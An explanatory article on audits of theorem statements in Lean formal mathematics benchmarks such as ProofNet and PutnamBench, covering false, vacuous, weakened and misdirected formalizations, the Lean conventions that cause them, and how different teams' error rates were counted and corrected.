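# Audits of theorem statements in ProofNet, PutnamBench, FormalMATH and other formal mathematics benchmarks

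## What a formal benchmark statement is and how it can be wrong

A formal mathematics benchmark is a collection of mathematical problems written in a language that a computer can check. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. Many current benchmarks use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for stating theorems and checking their proofs, together with Mathlib, a large community library of definitions and theorems. The problems usually come from textbooks, research papers or competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A person or a language model has to translate each problem into Lean before a prover, an AI system that tries to produce formal proofs, can attempt it.

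Most mistakes arise in this translation. Lean checks proofs very reliably, but it doesn't compare the theorem with the original problem, so a Lean theorem can differ from its source without producing an error message. Several groups have therefore carried out statement audits, in which they compare the statements in published benchmarks with the original problems.

### From textbook sentence to score

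ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate textbook problems, includes an exercise that asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup of a finite group is a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of p.) The exercise, as stated in the textbook, is the source problem. The textbook solution uses p = 13. The number of Sylow 13-subgroups must divide 24 and leave remainder 1 when divided by 13, so it must be 1. A Sylow subgroup that is the only one for its prime is always normal.

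ProofNet's Lean version, with the names shortened, looks like this:

```lean
theorem order_312 (G : Type*) [Group G] [Finite G] (h : Nat.card G = 312) :
    ∃ p, ∃ P : Sylow p G, P.Normal := by sorry
```

The first line lets the prover assume that G is a finite group with 312 elements. The second line states the claim that G has a normal Sylow p-subgroup P for some number p. Together they form the formalization, the formal statement meant to express the source problem. `sorry` stands where the proof should be. According to Mathlib Manual's *Control flow*, it is a temporary placeholder that closes any goal, and Lean gives a warning whenever a proof contains it. Benchmark makers use it to publish a statement without a proof, and the prover's task is to replace it with a real proof.

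The kernel, a small program inside Lean, then checks whether the proof establishes the statement. If it does, the evaluation script records a success. The score is the number of successes out of the number of statements. For example, *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that proved 669 of the 672 statements in PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems.

The statement about groups of order 312 passes all these steps, but it is wrong. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that it does not require p to be prime or to divide 312. A prover can therefore choose p = 1. Under Mathlib's definition, the one-element subgroup is then a Sylow 1-subgroup, and it is normal in every group. Requiring only that p be prime would not fix the statement, because 5 is a prime that does not divide 312, and the Sylow 5-subgroup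 is again the one-element subgroup. The kernel correctly accepts the trivial proof, and the score goes up by one even though nobody has proved the exercise.

So the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. In The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers likewise distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Even their strictest procedure, which checks a proof with several independently written kernels, assumes that the statement contains no human error. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* notes that anyone can write a complicated definition and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and a proof of it may have nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. For a theorem that Mathlib does not already state, these guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the statement matches the claim.

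Faults in the software that accepts proofs are separate from errors in the statements. For example, a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 let the `apply?` command report success for theorems that the kernel had never checked.

### Kinds of fault

A formalization is faithful if it expresses the same claim as its source problem. Each example below, from the collection of Ammanamanchi and colleagues, has the source problem on the first line and an abridged Lean claim on the second.

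A *false statement* is a formalization that someone can disprove, so no sound prover can ever solve it.

```lean
-- Source: for which day t from 1 to 6 is t² − 12t + 180 equal to 160?  (t = 2)
(t : ℕ) (h : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) : t^2 - 12*t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2
```

The natural numbers, ℕ, are the wrong number system here. Subtraction on ℕ never goes below zero, so for every day from 1 to 6, `t^2 - 12*t` is 0 and the whole expression is 180. It never equals 160, and t = 2 is a counterexample.

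In a *vacuous statement*, the hypotheses contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the statement is provable whatever its conclusion.

```lean
-- Source: if the terms a_d, over all divisors d of n, sum to 2ⁿ for each n ≥ 1, then n divides a_n
(h : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2^n) : ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

The Lean hypothesis also covers n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. At n = 0 the hypothesis therefore becomes 0 = 1, which no sequence satisfies. Substituting n = 0 is enough to prove the formal statement, without the number theory that the real theorem requires.

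A *weakened statement* is true but claims less than the source problem. The exercise on groups of order 312 is one case. Another is a problem from the 1983 IMO, where F stands for a certain polynomial in the side lengths of a triangle:

```lean
-- Source: prove that F(a, b, c) ≥ 0, and determine when equality occurs
... : 0 ≤ F a b c
```

The formal statement omits the second half of the task, so a prover gets full credit for proving only the inequality, which would lose a contestant marks.

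A *strengthened statement* claims more than the source problem, usually because a hypothesis has gone missing.

```lean
-- Source: V finite-dimensional, T linear on V; some subspace U meets ker T only in 0, and T(U) = T(V)
(T : V →ₗ[F] W) : ∃ U : Submodule F V, U ⊓ ker T = ⊥ ∧ U.map T = range T
```

The Lean version does not assume finite dimension, but it is still true. Given the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, even in infinite dimension, and a complement of ker T is the required U. Ammanamanchi and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat finite dimension as a hypothesis without which the result need not hold. They also describe statements with missing hypotheses as weaker than intended, but a theorem with fewer hypotheses is logically stronger because it applies to more cases. If the result depends on the missing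 hypothesis, the stronger statement is false. For example, an early formalization of an Asian Pacific competition problem about 997 points in the plane omitted the condition that the points are distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one midpoint instead of the required 1,991.

The last kind is a statement that is *true but about something else*.

```lean
-- Source: f obeys three given rules; determine f(4, 1981)
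... : ∀ y, f 4 (y + 1) = 2^(f 4 y + 3) - 3
```

This formula, from a 1981 IMO problem, is a useful step towards the answer, but the Lean theorem never asks for the value.

### What a prover can and cannot expose

False statements are the easiest to catch, because a prover can try to prove their negation. In Li and colleagues' system, when an AI agent flags a statement as possibly false, it starts two parallel attempts, one to prove the negation and one to construct a concrete counterexample. The system counts the statement as false only if Lean accepts one of the two. Using Claude Opus 5, it proved 90 of the 100 statements in FATE-X, an advanced algebra benchmark, and disproved 6. In PutnamBench, it disproved two of the three statements it had not proved. Failure to find a proof is much weaker evidence that a statement is false, since the theorem may just be hard.

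Vacuous statements show up as successes. Someone who reads the proof will notice that it derives a contradiction from the hypotheses and never uses the conclusion, but nobody can tell this from the score. The only sign of a weakened statement is a proof that looks too short for the problem. A strengthened statement that is still true gives no sign at all. It may be harder to prove, but it does little harm because its proof also covers the source problem.

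The hardest kind of error to catch is a formal statement that is true but does not express the original problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which the answer to a problem was 129, but the Lean statement claimed only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. An automatic check rated 73.6% of 314 proved statements as correct and non-trivial. After one person read 45 of them, the estimated share that were faithful to the original problems was about 43%. The sample is small and the statements did not come from an established benchmark, so this estimate is weak evidence about ProofNet or PutnamBench.

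*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test that can detect some unfaithful statements of problems with exactly one answer. It puts eight candidate answers, one right and seven wrong, into the same Lean statement and runs provers on each version. If the provers succeed with two different answers, the statement does not determine the answer uniquely. The test flagged 225 statements over all runs, and two judges agreed that 187 of them were unfaithful. They also agreed that 17 were faithful, but reversed all 17 verdicts after learning that two answers had been proved. The test misses any unfaithful statement for which the provers succeed with only one answer.

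### Lean conventions behind many faults

Several of these faults come from the same design decision. A function in Lean has to return a value of the declared type for every input, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined, so library authors assign a default value, usually zero. A translator who copies a formula symbol by symbol often omits the conditions that experienced users add because they know the defaults.

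In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* gives 8 − 20 = 0 as an example. This affects a statement in FormalMATH, a large benchmark of competition and university problems, about the set M of numbers a² + 1 and the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains every element of M and also 1, so M is a proper subset of N. In Lean, b² − 4b is 0 for b from 1 to 4, so the smallest element of N is 5. Every element of N is then in M, but M also contains 2, so N is a proper subset of M.

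In Lean, division on natural numbers discards the remainder. The smallest n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5 in ordinary arithmetic, but with Lean's natural-number division it is 9, because 1/2 is 0 and n/9 first exceeds 0 at n = 9. A theorem that gives 5 as the answer is therefore false.

In Lean, dividing a natural number or a real number by zero gives zero, so x = 0 solves the equation 1/x = 0, which has no solution in ordinary mathematics. The square root of a negative real is also zero, so every negative number solves √x = 0.

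Translators use the type `Fin n` for lists of n things. It contains the numbers 0 to n − 1, whereas textbooks mostly write a₁ to aₙ. One ProofNet exercise asks for an inequality in which the j-th term of one sum is multiplied by j and the j-th term of another is divided by j. If j starts at 0, the first term of one sum is multiplied by 0 and the first term of the other is divided by 0. For lists of length one, the right-hand side is then 0, and the inequality fails whenever both entries are non-zero.

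Lean's `autoImplicit` option also lets it treat an undeclared name as a new variable that could stand for anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Headers and Signatures* lists the option as on by default and gives an example in which `Answer` is misspelled as `Asnwer`. In ordinary programming, later code soon produces an error, but a benchmark statement is followed only by `sorry`, so the file compiles and the theorem is about an arbitrary object instead of the intended one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers switch the option off. Programs can search for many of these hazards automatically.

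### Three meanings of "error rate"

When an audit reports that some percentage of a benchmark is wrong, the number may be any of three things.

A reported error rate may be the share of statements that someone has disproved. This is the most certain figure, because each case comes with a proof, but it leaves out every vacuous, weakened or misdirected statement. It can also include faithful statements, since an accurate translation of a false textbook problem is also false.

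An audit's error rate may be the share of statements that a reader judges unfaithful. This measure comes closest to what a user of the benchmark wants to know, but it depends on how strict the reader is. For example, many competition problems require finding a value, while the Lean version supplies the value and requires only a proof that it is right. Some auditors count that as a fault, and others accept it as a convention.

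The reported figure may instead be the share of statements that a tool flags. A flag means that a statement contains something risky, such as a division without a visible guarantee that the divisor is non-zero. The guarantee may be there in a form the tool does not recognise, and a statement with no risky symbols can still express the wrong problem.

Audits of miniF2F, the best-known earlier case, report very different figures because they count different things. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of the benchmark's 488 competition problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements, but it counted only 16 problems, about 3%, as unprovable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their tools on one of the several copies in circulation and got 135 findings, 6 of which came with a proof that the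 statement was unprovable or vacuous. The 135 findings do not mean that 28% of the 488 statements are faulty, because one statement can trigger several findings and some findings are false alarms.

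## ProofNet: 371 textbook exercises and two rechecks

ProofNet is a collection of 371 exercises from undergraduate mathematics. Zhangir Azerbayev and five colleagues released it in 2023 for Lean 3, the predecessor of the current Lean 4. The exercises come mainly from popular textbooks on real and complex analysis, linear algebra, abstract algebra and topology. Each entry has the exercise and a proof in English, plus a formal statement without a formal proof. The entries are split into a validation set of 185, for use while developing a system, and a test set of 186.

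Researchers use ProofNet to test provers and autoformalization models, which translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language. They can judge a model's translation of an English exercise by comparing it with ProofNet's own formal statement, the reference formalization. Both uses assume that ProofNet's statement is faithful to the exercise.

Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 entries (31.8%). An, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Ground False*, judged 204 of 367 entries unfaithful (56%). The two teams appear to have examined largely the same statements, so the gap must come mainly from what each counted as a mistake and how it searched.

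### From Lean 3 to Lean 4

Lean 4 cannot read files written for Lean 3, so anyone who wanted to test a Lean 4 prover on ProofNet first had to rewrite the statements. Vishwakarma (2024) announced such a port in March 2024 in *ProofNet ported in Lean 4*, a message on the Lean community's forum. Vishwakarma and Abhijit Chakraborty had translated the statements by hand to evaluate their own prover. The developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an openly available prover, published another port.

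Porting a statement means changing its syntax and updating the names of Mathlib's definitions, which can be done without checking the Lean 3 statement against the textbook. Poiroux and colleagues examined the two ports and found direct translations with minimal changes. A mistake in a Lean 3 statement could therefore pass into Lean 4.

### The 2024 recheck

Auguste Poiroux, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, came across the problem while running experiments on ProofNet. In *ProofNet fix*, a November 2024 post on the Lean forum, Poiroux (2024) reported that the English and formal statements seemed to differ in meaning in more than 25% of the pairs in the Lean 4 versions. Many of the same errors also appeared to be in the Lean 3 original.

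The message came with a website where readers could compare the corrected statements with the earlier ones. Poiroux was fairly confident in most of the corrections but, not being an expert in Lean or Mathlib, warned that some errors might remain and some corrections might have introduced new ones.

Poiroux and colleagues later described how they made the corrections. They first read all the statements, then ran DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on the benchmark and read the proofs it found, looking for any that exploited a flaw they had missed. They also searched for counterexamples with the Lean tools `slim_check` and `plausible`, which substitute sample values for a statement's variables and report any for which the statement fails. Finally, they checked for contradictory hypotheses. They went through this cycle three times, each time starting from the latest corrected version.

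Testing sample values works well for statements about whole numbers but much less well for statements about an arbitrary group or metric space, because there is no simple way to generate a representative sample of all groups or metric spaces. Much of ProofNet is abstract in this way, so the result depended heavily on reading the statements.

#### The reaction on the Lean forum

Nobody in the forum discussion disputed the estimate. Jason Rute, who had also commented on Vishwakarma's port, replied that miniF2F had the same problems and called the Lean benchmarks "a big mess". Qi Liu suggested inspecting the Lean 4 version of miniF2F.

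Rute first thought a program had translated ProofNet's statements, which would have made such errors inevitable. Poiroux doubted this because the original paper reported only 16% accuracy for its best autoformalization method, and Rute agreed that he had misremembered. Rute also suggested that the task should probably have been to prove or disprove each theorem. A false statement would then still be a usable problem, although a weakened or vacuous one would remain too easy.

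Most of the discussion was about whether a corrected version would come too late. Poiroux planned to publish the corrected version only on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hoping that fewer developers would train on it there. Rute answered that Hugging Face datasets are prime training material. Alex Meiburg then gave ChatGPT the first half of a ProofNet exercise and got back a nearly perfect second half, with "a point" in place of "infinitely many points". Meiburg took this as evidence of memorization. Poiroux replied that the English exercises come from published textbooks anyway, and that memorization of the formal statements would be the real concern.

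#### What changed in ProofNet#

Poiroux had intended to call the corrected benchmark "ProofNet 1.1" but released it as ProofNet#. Its Hugging Face page (*ProofNet#*, by the account PAug) lists the same split into 185 and 186 entries and compatibility with Lean 4.7.0 to 4.16.0-rc2. The team changed only the formal statements, so earlier results that did not depend on them, such as human ratings of a model's translations, still stand. The published version of the paper, Poiroux et al. (2025), *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, presents the corrected benchmark as one of its main contributions.

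Some of the changes look like modernization but alter the mathematics. One exercise, from Walter Rudin's analysis textbook, asks for a proof that every closed set in a separable metric space is the union of a perfect set, which may be empty, and a set that is at most countable. A perfect set is a closed set in which every point is a limit point, so that other points of the set lie arbitrarily close to it. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet came out. The original statement therefore described one as a closed set that equals its set of cluster points. ProofNet# uses the definition that Mathlib has since added:

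```lean
∃ P₁ P₂ : Set X, A = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∧ Perfect P₁ ∧ Set.Countable P₂
```

Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat the two descriptions as interchangeable on paper and present the change as an example of drift between versions. The descriptions are interchangeable if "cluster point" means "limit point", as it often does in textbooks. In Mathlib, however, `ClusterPt` also covers a point of the set with no other points of the set near it. Every closed set equals its set of cluster points in this sense, so the extra condition excludes no closed set. A prover could therefore prove the statement trivially by taking the whole closed set as P₁ and the empty set as P₂. With Mathlib's `Perfect`, proving the statement again requires proving the real theorem.

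ProofNet#, the corrected version, still has faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' automated checkers found counterexamples to five statements in the original ProofNet and to one in ProofNet#. In total, they reported 82 findings for the original and 67 for ProofNet#. Most findings are only warnings, so the small drop is a poor measure of how much the correction achieved.

### The 2026 recheck

An and colleagues observe that users take benchmark statements on faith. Benchmark makers usually publish a statement without a formal proof, so nothing guarantees that it is provable. Usually only the makers have judged whether it is faithful, and An and colleagues call such judgments inherently subjective.

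The audit found that 104 of the 367 ProofNet statements (28%) were mathematically false and another 100 (27%) were not false but still unfaithful. In total, 204 were unfaithful, or 56% after rounding, and the remaining 163 passed. ProofNet has 371 entries, so the count leaves out four.

Adding the two groups assumes that every false statement is also unfaithful, which is reasonable here because most textbook exercises that ask for a proof are true.

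#### Provability, logical strength and root cause

An and colleagues classify errors by provability, logical strength and root cause. Provability is whether the formal statement can be proved. Logical strength is whether it claims more or less than the exercise. The root cause is the translation mistake that produced the difference, such as a forgotten hypothesis or the wrong number system.

The axes are separate because the same kind of mistake can have opposite effects, as four ProofNet statements show. The labels in the table are illustrations, not the team's own verdicts.

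| Exercise | Provability | Logical strength | Root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of order 312 | provable | weaker | no conditions on p |
| Subspace that meets ker T only in 0 (Axler 3.8) | provable | stronger | "finite-dimensional" missing |
| Inequality with terms weighted by j | disprovable | different claim | j starts at 0 instead of 1 |
| Theorem for real and complex vector spaces | provable | weaker | complex numbers only |

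In the first two rows, the translator left out a condition. The first statement omits conditions on p that the prover had to show, which makes it trivial. The second omits the assumption of finite dimension, which makes it more general. Recording both errors only as "missing condition" would not show which way each one affects the benchmark.

Logical strength is also hard to define, because any two theorems imply each other in ordinary logic. One can prove either without using the other. By that standard, the trivial statement about groups of order 312 would be equivalent to the real exercise. A useful comparison requires checking whether one statement follows from the other by a short, direct argument.

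Poiroux and colleagues met the same difficulty when they built BEq+, a program that compares two Lean statements by trying to prove each from the other. One of its search commands could use any theorem in Mathlib, so BEq+ could count unrelated true theorems as equivalent. It therefore accepts a proof found by that command only if the proof uses the other statement. BEq+ almost never accepts a wrong translation, but on a test set of 3,752 labelled translations it recognized only 48.3% of the correct ones. Failure to find a short proof in both directions is thus weak evidence that two statements differ, and someone still has to compare their meanings.

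#### The checking process

An and colleagues used Lean provability checks to look for false statements, had a language model judge whether each statement was faithful, and had people review the results. They published the corrected statements as ProofNet-Verified and ran the same process on six other benchmarks.

The result is firmer for the 104 false statements than for the other 100. Those depend on how the exercise is interpreted, which the language model and the reviewers could both get wrong.

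*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) provides a partial check on these verdicts by comparing the labels from *Ground False* with the answers several automatic judges gave on the ProofNet pairs. GPT-5.5, judging one pair at a time, accepted 26 of the 204 statements labelled unfaithful and rejected 13 of the 163 labelled faithful, so it agreed with the labels in about 89% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient, accepting 44 of the unfaithful statements and rejecting one of the faithful ones.

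Mei and Douglas also built a stricter method, combining two comparisons by language models with numerical tests and a search for vacuous statements. It flagged 24 of the 163 statements labelled faithful, and expert review confirmed defects in two of those 24. This suggests that An and colleagues missed few errors, although the stricter method could have missed some of the same ones. The result is weaker evidence that all 204 negative verdicts are right. The agreement with GPT-5.5 is reassuring, but *Ground False* also used a language model as a judge, and two such models may misread an exercise in the same way.

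#### An error that only the textbook reveals

One correction in ProofNet-Verified shows how fine some of these judgments are. It concerns an exercise from Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* about a vector space V and the set of operators on it, which the book writes as L(V). Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, reproduce both versions. The formal statement released with ProofNet assumes that V is a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers:

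```lean
[InnerProductSpace ℂ V] [FiniteDimensional ℂ V]
```

The English exercise does not contradict this, because it does not define V or L(V) or specify a number system. But earlier in the book, Axler explains that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers, and the exercise is meant to cover both. The corrected statement therefore introduces a variable F with the condition `[RCLike F]`, which in Mathlib covers both the real and complex numbers.

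The original statement is weakened, since a proof of it leaves out the real case. A prover's proof of it might look normal, and if the theorem is true, no counterexample exists. Only a reader who knows what the book said several chapters earlier can discover the fault. ProofNet's entries do not include that information, since they contain the exercise and its proof but not the surrounding chapter.

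Feng and colleagues measured how often this kind of missing context affects an automatic judge. From ProofNet-Verified and four other sources, they collected 85 pairs of English and formal statements that nobody can classify without the surrounding text, because the formal statement is faithful under one reasonable reading and unfaithful under another. GPT-6 Astra recognized only 28.2% of the pairs as undecidable and gave a verdict on the rest, usually "unfaithful". When the researchers supplied the context, it judged both readings correctly for 96.9% of the pairs.

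### Why one team counted 118 and the other 204

The available evidence suggests that both teams checked roughly the same statements, so the rise from 31.8% to 56% between 2024 and 2026 does not show that ProofNet deteriorated. Poiroux and colleagues started from the two Lean 4 ports, which follow the original closely. Mei and Douglas attach the verdicts from *Ground False* to the original 2023 release. Feng and colleagues, whose paper shares an author, Xujie Si, with *Ground False*, also describe the complex-numbers statement as the one released with the original ProofNet. The code in their paper uses Lean 4 names, so the 2026 team probably worked from a Lean 4 version of the original statements and not from ProofNet#.

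If so, at least 86 of the 204 statements were not among the 118 that the first team found faulty, and switching from the original ProofNet to ProofNet# does not remove all the errors that the later team reported. Those errors, such as covering only the complex numbers, were already in the statements in 2023.

Part of the difference may arise because the teams judged the Lean code against different standards. Poiroux and colleagues call a formalization correct if it has the same meaning as "the provided natural language statement". For the exercise about operators, that statement doesn't specify the number system, so a careful reader could accept the version that uses complex numbers. The reviewers behind ProofNet-Verified rejected it because the book's convention also includes the real numbers. Both readings are defensible, but they give different error rates because most exercises in the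 benchmark depend on notation and assumptions from earlier in the chapter.

The later team could also settle more cases by machine. In 2024, an open prover such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 could prove only a minority of undergraduate exercises, and testing sample values for counterexamples seldom helps in abstract algebra or topology. The checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues, which also look for concrete counterexamples, disproved only five of the original ProofNet statements, while An and colleagues classified 104 as false. By 2026, provers could solve almost all of PutnamBench's competition problems, and a system that can prove difficult theorems can also disprove many false statements by proving their negations.

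Of these two causes, better provers would mostly add false statements to the count, and a stricter comparison with the textbook would mostly add statements that are true but unfaithful. The totals don't show how much each cause contributed, but both teams have published their corrected versions, so someone could find out by matching the entries one by one. The better estimate of how many original statements differ from the textbook's meaning is 56%, and the better estimate of how many no prover could solve is 28%.

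### Two missing conditions, worked through

The statement about groups of order 312 is exercise 4.5.14 in ProofNet's selection from *Abstract Algebra* by David Dummit and Richard Foote. As the previous section explained, a prover can prove the Lean version immediately by choosing p = 1, and requiring p to be prime would not be enough to fix it.

Requiring only that p divide 312 would not work either, since 1 divides 312. Even if the statement excluded 1, a prover could choose p = 312. Mathlib calls a group a p-group if, for every element g, some power gᵐ equals the identity, where m is itself a power of p. It does not require p to be prime. In a group with 312 elements, g³¹² is always the identity, so the whole group counts as a 312-group. It is then its own Sylow 312-subgroup, and a group is always a normal subgroup of itself. A faithful statement needs both conditions:

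```lean
∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ 312 ∧ ∃ P : Sylow p G, P.Normal
```

Now p can only be 2, 3 or 13, and the proof requires some group theory. The fault in the original is easy to miss because mathematicians assume that the p in "Sylow p-subgroup" is prime. A search for counterexamples would not find it, since the faulty statement is true. A person would most likely catch it by reading a prover's successful proof, as Poiroux and colleagues did in their second step, and noticing that it starts by setting p to 1.

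The formal statement of Axler's exercise 3.8 has the opposite fault, because it omits the assumption that V is finite-dimensional. The exercise is to prove that V has a subspace U that meets the kernel of T only in 0 and satisfies T(U) = T(V). Contrary to what Ammanamanchi and colleagues write, this holds without that assumption.

For an infinite-dimensional example, let V be the space of all real polynomials and let T be differentiation. The kernel of T consists of the constants. Let U be the set of polynomials with no constant term. The only constant in U is 0, and removing a polynomial's constant term doesn't change its derivative, so every derivative is the derivative of some polynomial in U. U therefore meets the exercise's requirements.

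The general proof works in the same way. Among all subspaces that meet the kernel only in 0, choose a U that cannot be made any larger. Such a U exists by Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. Suppose some v in V were not the sum of a vector in U and a vector in the kernel. Then the span of U and v would be a larger subspace that still meets the kernel only in 0, which contradicts the choice of U. Every v in V is therefore a sum u + k, with u in U and k in the kernel. Then T(v) = T(u) + T(k) = T(u), so T(U) = T(V).

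Axler's book deals mostly with finite-dimensional spaces, where one can build U by extending a basis of the kernel, without Zorn's lemma. The hypothesis keeps the exercise within the methods students have learned. The auditors seem to have inferred from its presence in the book that the theorem would fail without it. A provability check guards against this kind of mistake because it can require a formal disproof of any statement believed to be false, and no disproof exists in this case.

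Exercise 3.8 belongs on a list of errors for testing autoformalization, but it need not be on one for testing provers. If a model correctly includes the assumption of finite dimension, its statement follows immediately from ProofNet's, but ProofNet's does not follow as directly from the model's. A comparison that requires each statement to be derived from the other, as BEq+ does, can then mark the more faithful translation as wrong.

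## PutnamBench: hand-written statements corrected by users and by provers

PutnamBench is a collection of formal statements of problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, a yearly exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. A team at the University of Texas at Austin wrote the statements and released them in July 2024. Two teams found ProofNet's errors by going through the whole benchmark, but most of the known errors in PutnamBench were found one at a time, when a Lean user happened to open a faulty file or an AI prover got stuck on one. One prover, Aleph, led to 28 corrections, and by August 2026 it had proved all 672 Lean statements.

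### Written by hand, released without proofs

*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents formal versions of 640 problems in the proof assistants Lean 4 and Isabelle, and of about two thirds of those problems in a third, Coq. A team of two doctoral students and five undergraduates wrote the statements, starting with the Lean versions. Each statement took about 25 minutes to write in one language and about 10 minutes for a second person to check.

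The team had few proofs and published none, partly to keep them out of models' training data. The methods it tried in Lean proved only one of the 640 statements, an easy problem called 1988 B1 (the year, session and problem number), so nobody had shown that the other 639 could be proved. Tsoukalas (2024) announced the benchmark on the Lean community's forum in *PutnamBench*, where he wrote that it was probably imperfect and asked for help with mistakes. The project page, UT Austin's *PutnamBench*, also asks readers to report faulty formalizations.

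### The slot for the answer

Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Earlier benchmarks such as miniF2F write the answer into the theorem. Tsoukalas and colleagues put the answer in a separate definition, so that a prover can either receive it or have to supply it. For example, 2020 A3 asks whether a certain infinite series converges. It does not, so the official answer is `False`:

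```lean
abbrev putnam_2020_a3_solution : Prop := False
theorem putnam_2020_a3 ... : (the series converges) ↔ putnam_2020_a3_solution
```

The words in brackets stand for a longer Lean expression. The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", so proving the theorem amounts to proving that the series does not converge.

On the day of the release, the mathematician Adam Topaz objected that a solver could fill the answer slot with the question itself. If the definition is "the series converges", the theorem becomes "the series converges if and only if the series converges", which can be proved in one step. Requiring a Boolean value, true or false, does not prevent this. Topaz showed that Lean's classical logic lets the Riemann hypothesis be written as a Boolean value, so a solver could submit that value without working out whether the hypothesis holds.

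Mario Carneiro, a Lean developer, replied that the answer has to be literally `True` or `False`, which a program can check. A proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to `True` would prove the hypothesis. This requirement is enough for yes-or-no questions, but many Putnam answers are formulas or sets. For those, a checker would need a rule for what counts as a finished answer, and Tsoukalas acknowledged that the team had none.

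The objection did not affect the team's published scores, because the team had inserted the official answers before running any prover. Such scores measure only the ability to prove a given answer, and Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that finding the answer can be most of the difficulty.

### What readers noticed on the first day

David Renshaw, who maintains another collection of competition problems in Lean, reported a fault 23 minutes after the announcement. It was in 2008 B5, which the team had chosen as an example for its paper. The problem asks for all continuously differentiable functions f for which f(q) is rational and has the same denominator as q, for every rational q. The answer is the functions x + n and −x + n, where n is a whole number. The Lean statement in the July 2024 paper ends like this:

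```lean
(fsat : (ℝ → ℝ) → Prop := fun f => ∀ q : ℚ, fqsat f q)
: ∀ f : ℝ → ℝ, fsat f ↔ f ∈ solution
```

The translator meant `fsat` as an abbreviation for "f satisfies the conditions of the problem". But in a list of parameters, `:=` only supplies a default value, which Lean uses if someone later applies the theorem without choosing a value. The proof has to work for every value, so the theorem claims that every property of functions holds for exactly the functions x + n and −x + n. This is false, because some properties hold for no function.

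The later conference version of the paper has a repaired statement, which turns the intended meaning into a hypothesis:

```lean
(fqsat : (ℝ → ℝ) → ℚ → Prop)
(hfqsat : ∀ f q, fqsat f q ↔ ContDiff ℝ 1 f ∧ (∃ p : ℚ, p = f q ∧ p.den = q.den))
: ∀ f : ℝ → ℝ, (∀ q : ℚ, fqsat f q) ↔ f ∈ solution
```

A prover may now assume that `fqsat` means what the problem requires. Ten minutes after Renshaw's message, Topaz found another default value in the statement of 1988 A2.

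The team's check by a second person had missed a false statement in the paper's own example. The mistake is easy to overlook because `:=` introduces a definition almost everywhere else in Lean, so the line looks like a definition. The team could not have detected it from the scores either, because provers failed on 639 of 640 statements, and a failure on a false statement looks the same as a failure on a hard one.

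In August 2024 Eric Wieser, a Mathlib maintainer, found that the `autoImplicit` option described earlier had caused faults in what he called a handful of statements. By March 2025 Tsoukalas had thanked eight people by name for adding problems and fixing errors.

Ralph Furman's May 2025 complaint about 1988 B1 is less convincing. The problem is to show that every composite number has the form xy + xz + yz + 1 with x, y and z positive integers. The Lean statement is that ab has this form for any integers a and b that are at least 2. Furman argued that this makes the problem slightly easier because it gives the prover a factorization. But the competition's text defines a composite as a product ab of two such integers, so the formalization follows its source closely. Furman also found that language models did about equally well on both versions.

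### Area in three dimensions: 2013 A5

The first statement Wieser opened on the day of the release was 2013 A5. In this problem, each triple of points in a finite list is assigned a real number, and the area of each triangle is multiplied by the number for its triple. The problem is to prove that if the sum of these products is never negative, wherever the points lie in a plane, then it is never negative for points in three-dimensional space either. One proof uses projections of the triangles onto a plane. The sum for the projected triangles is never negative, and the average of each triangle's projected area over all directions of projection is half its actual area.

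Mathlib had no ready-made area of a triangle in space, so the team used the volume of the convex hull of the three points, which is the filled-in triangle. Mathlib's volume is ordinary area in two dimensions but ordinary volume in three, where a flat triangle has volume zero. As Wieser pointed out, the statement therefore gives areas of zero. Every term in the three-dimensional sum is zero, and the claim becomes 0 ≥ 0.

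This statement was so weak that it could be proved without using any of the problem's content. A prover that did so would have been credited with solving one of the harder problems in the competition.

Wieser suggested using the two-dimensional Hausdorff measure, which can measure a surface inside a space of higher dimension. It is roughly the sum of the squared diameters of tiny patches covering the surface. But Joseph Myers, who has written conventions for stating IMO problems in Lean, noticed a problem with the distance. The statement represented points by the type `Fin 3 → ℝ`, lists of three real numbers. In Mathlib, the distance between two such lists is the largest difference between corresponding coordinates, so the distance from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) is 1 and not √2.

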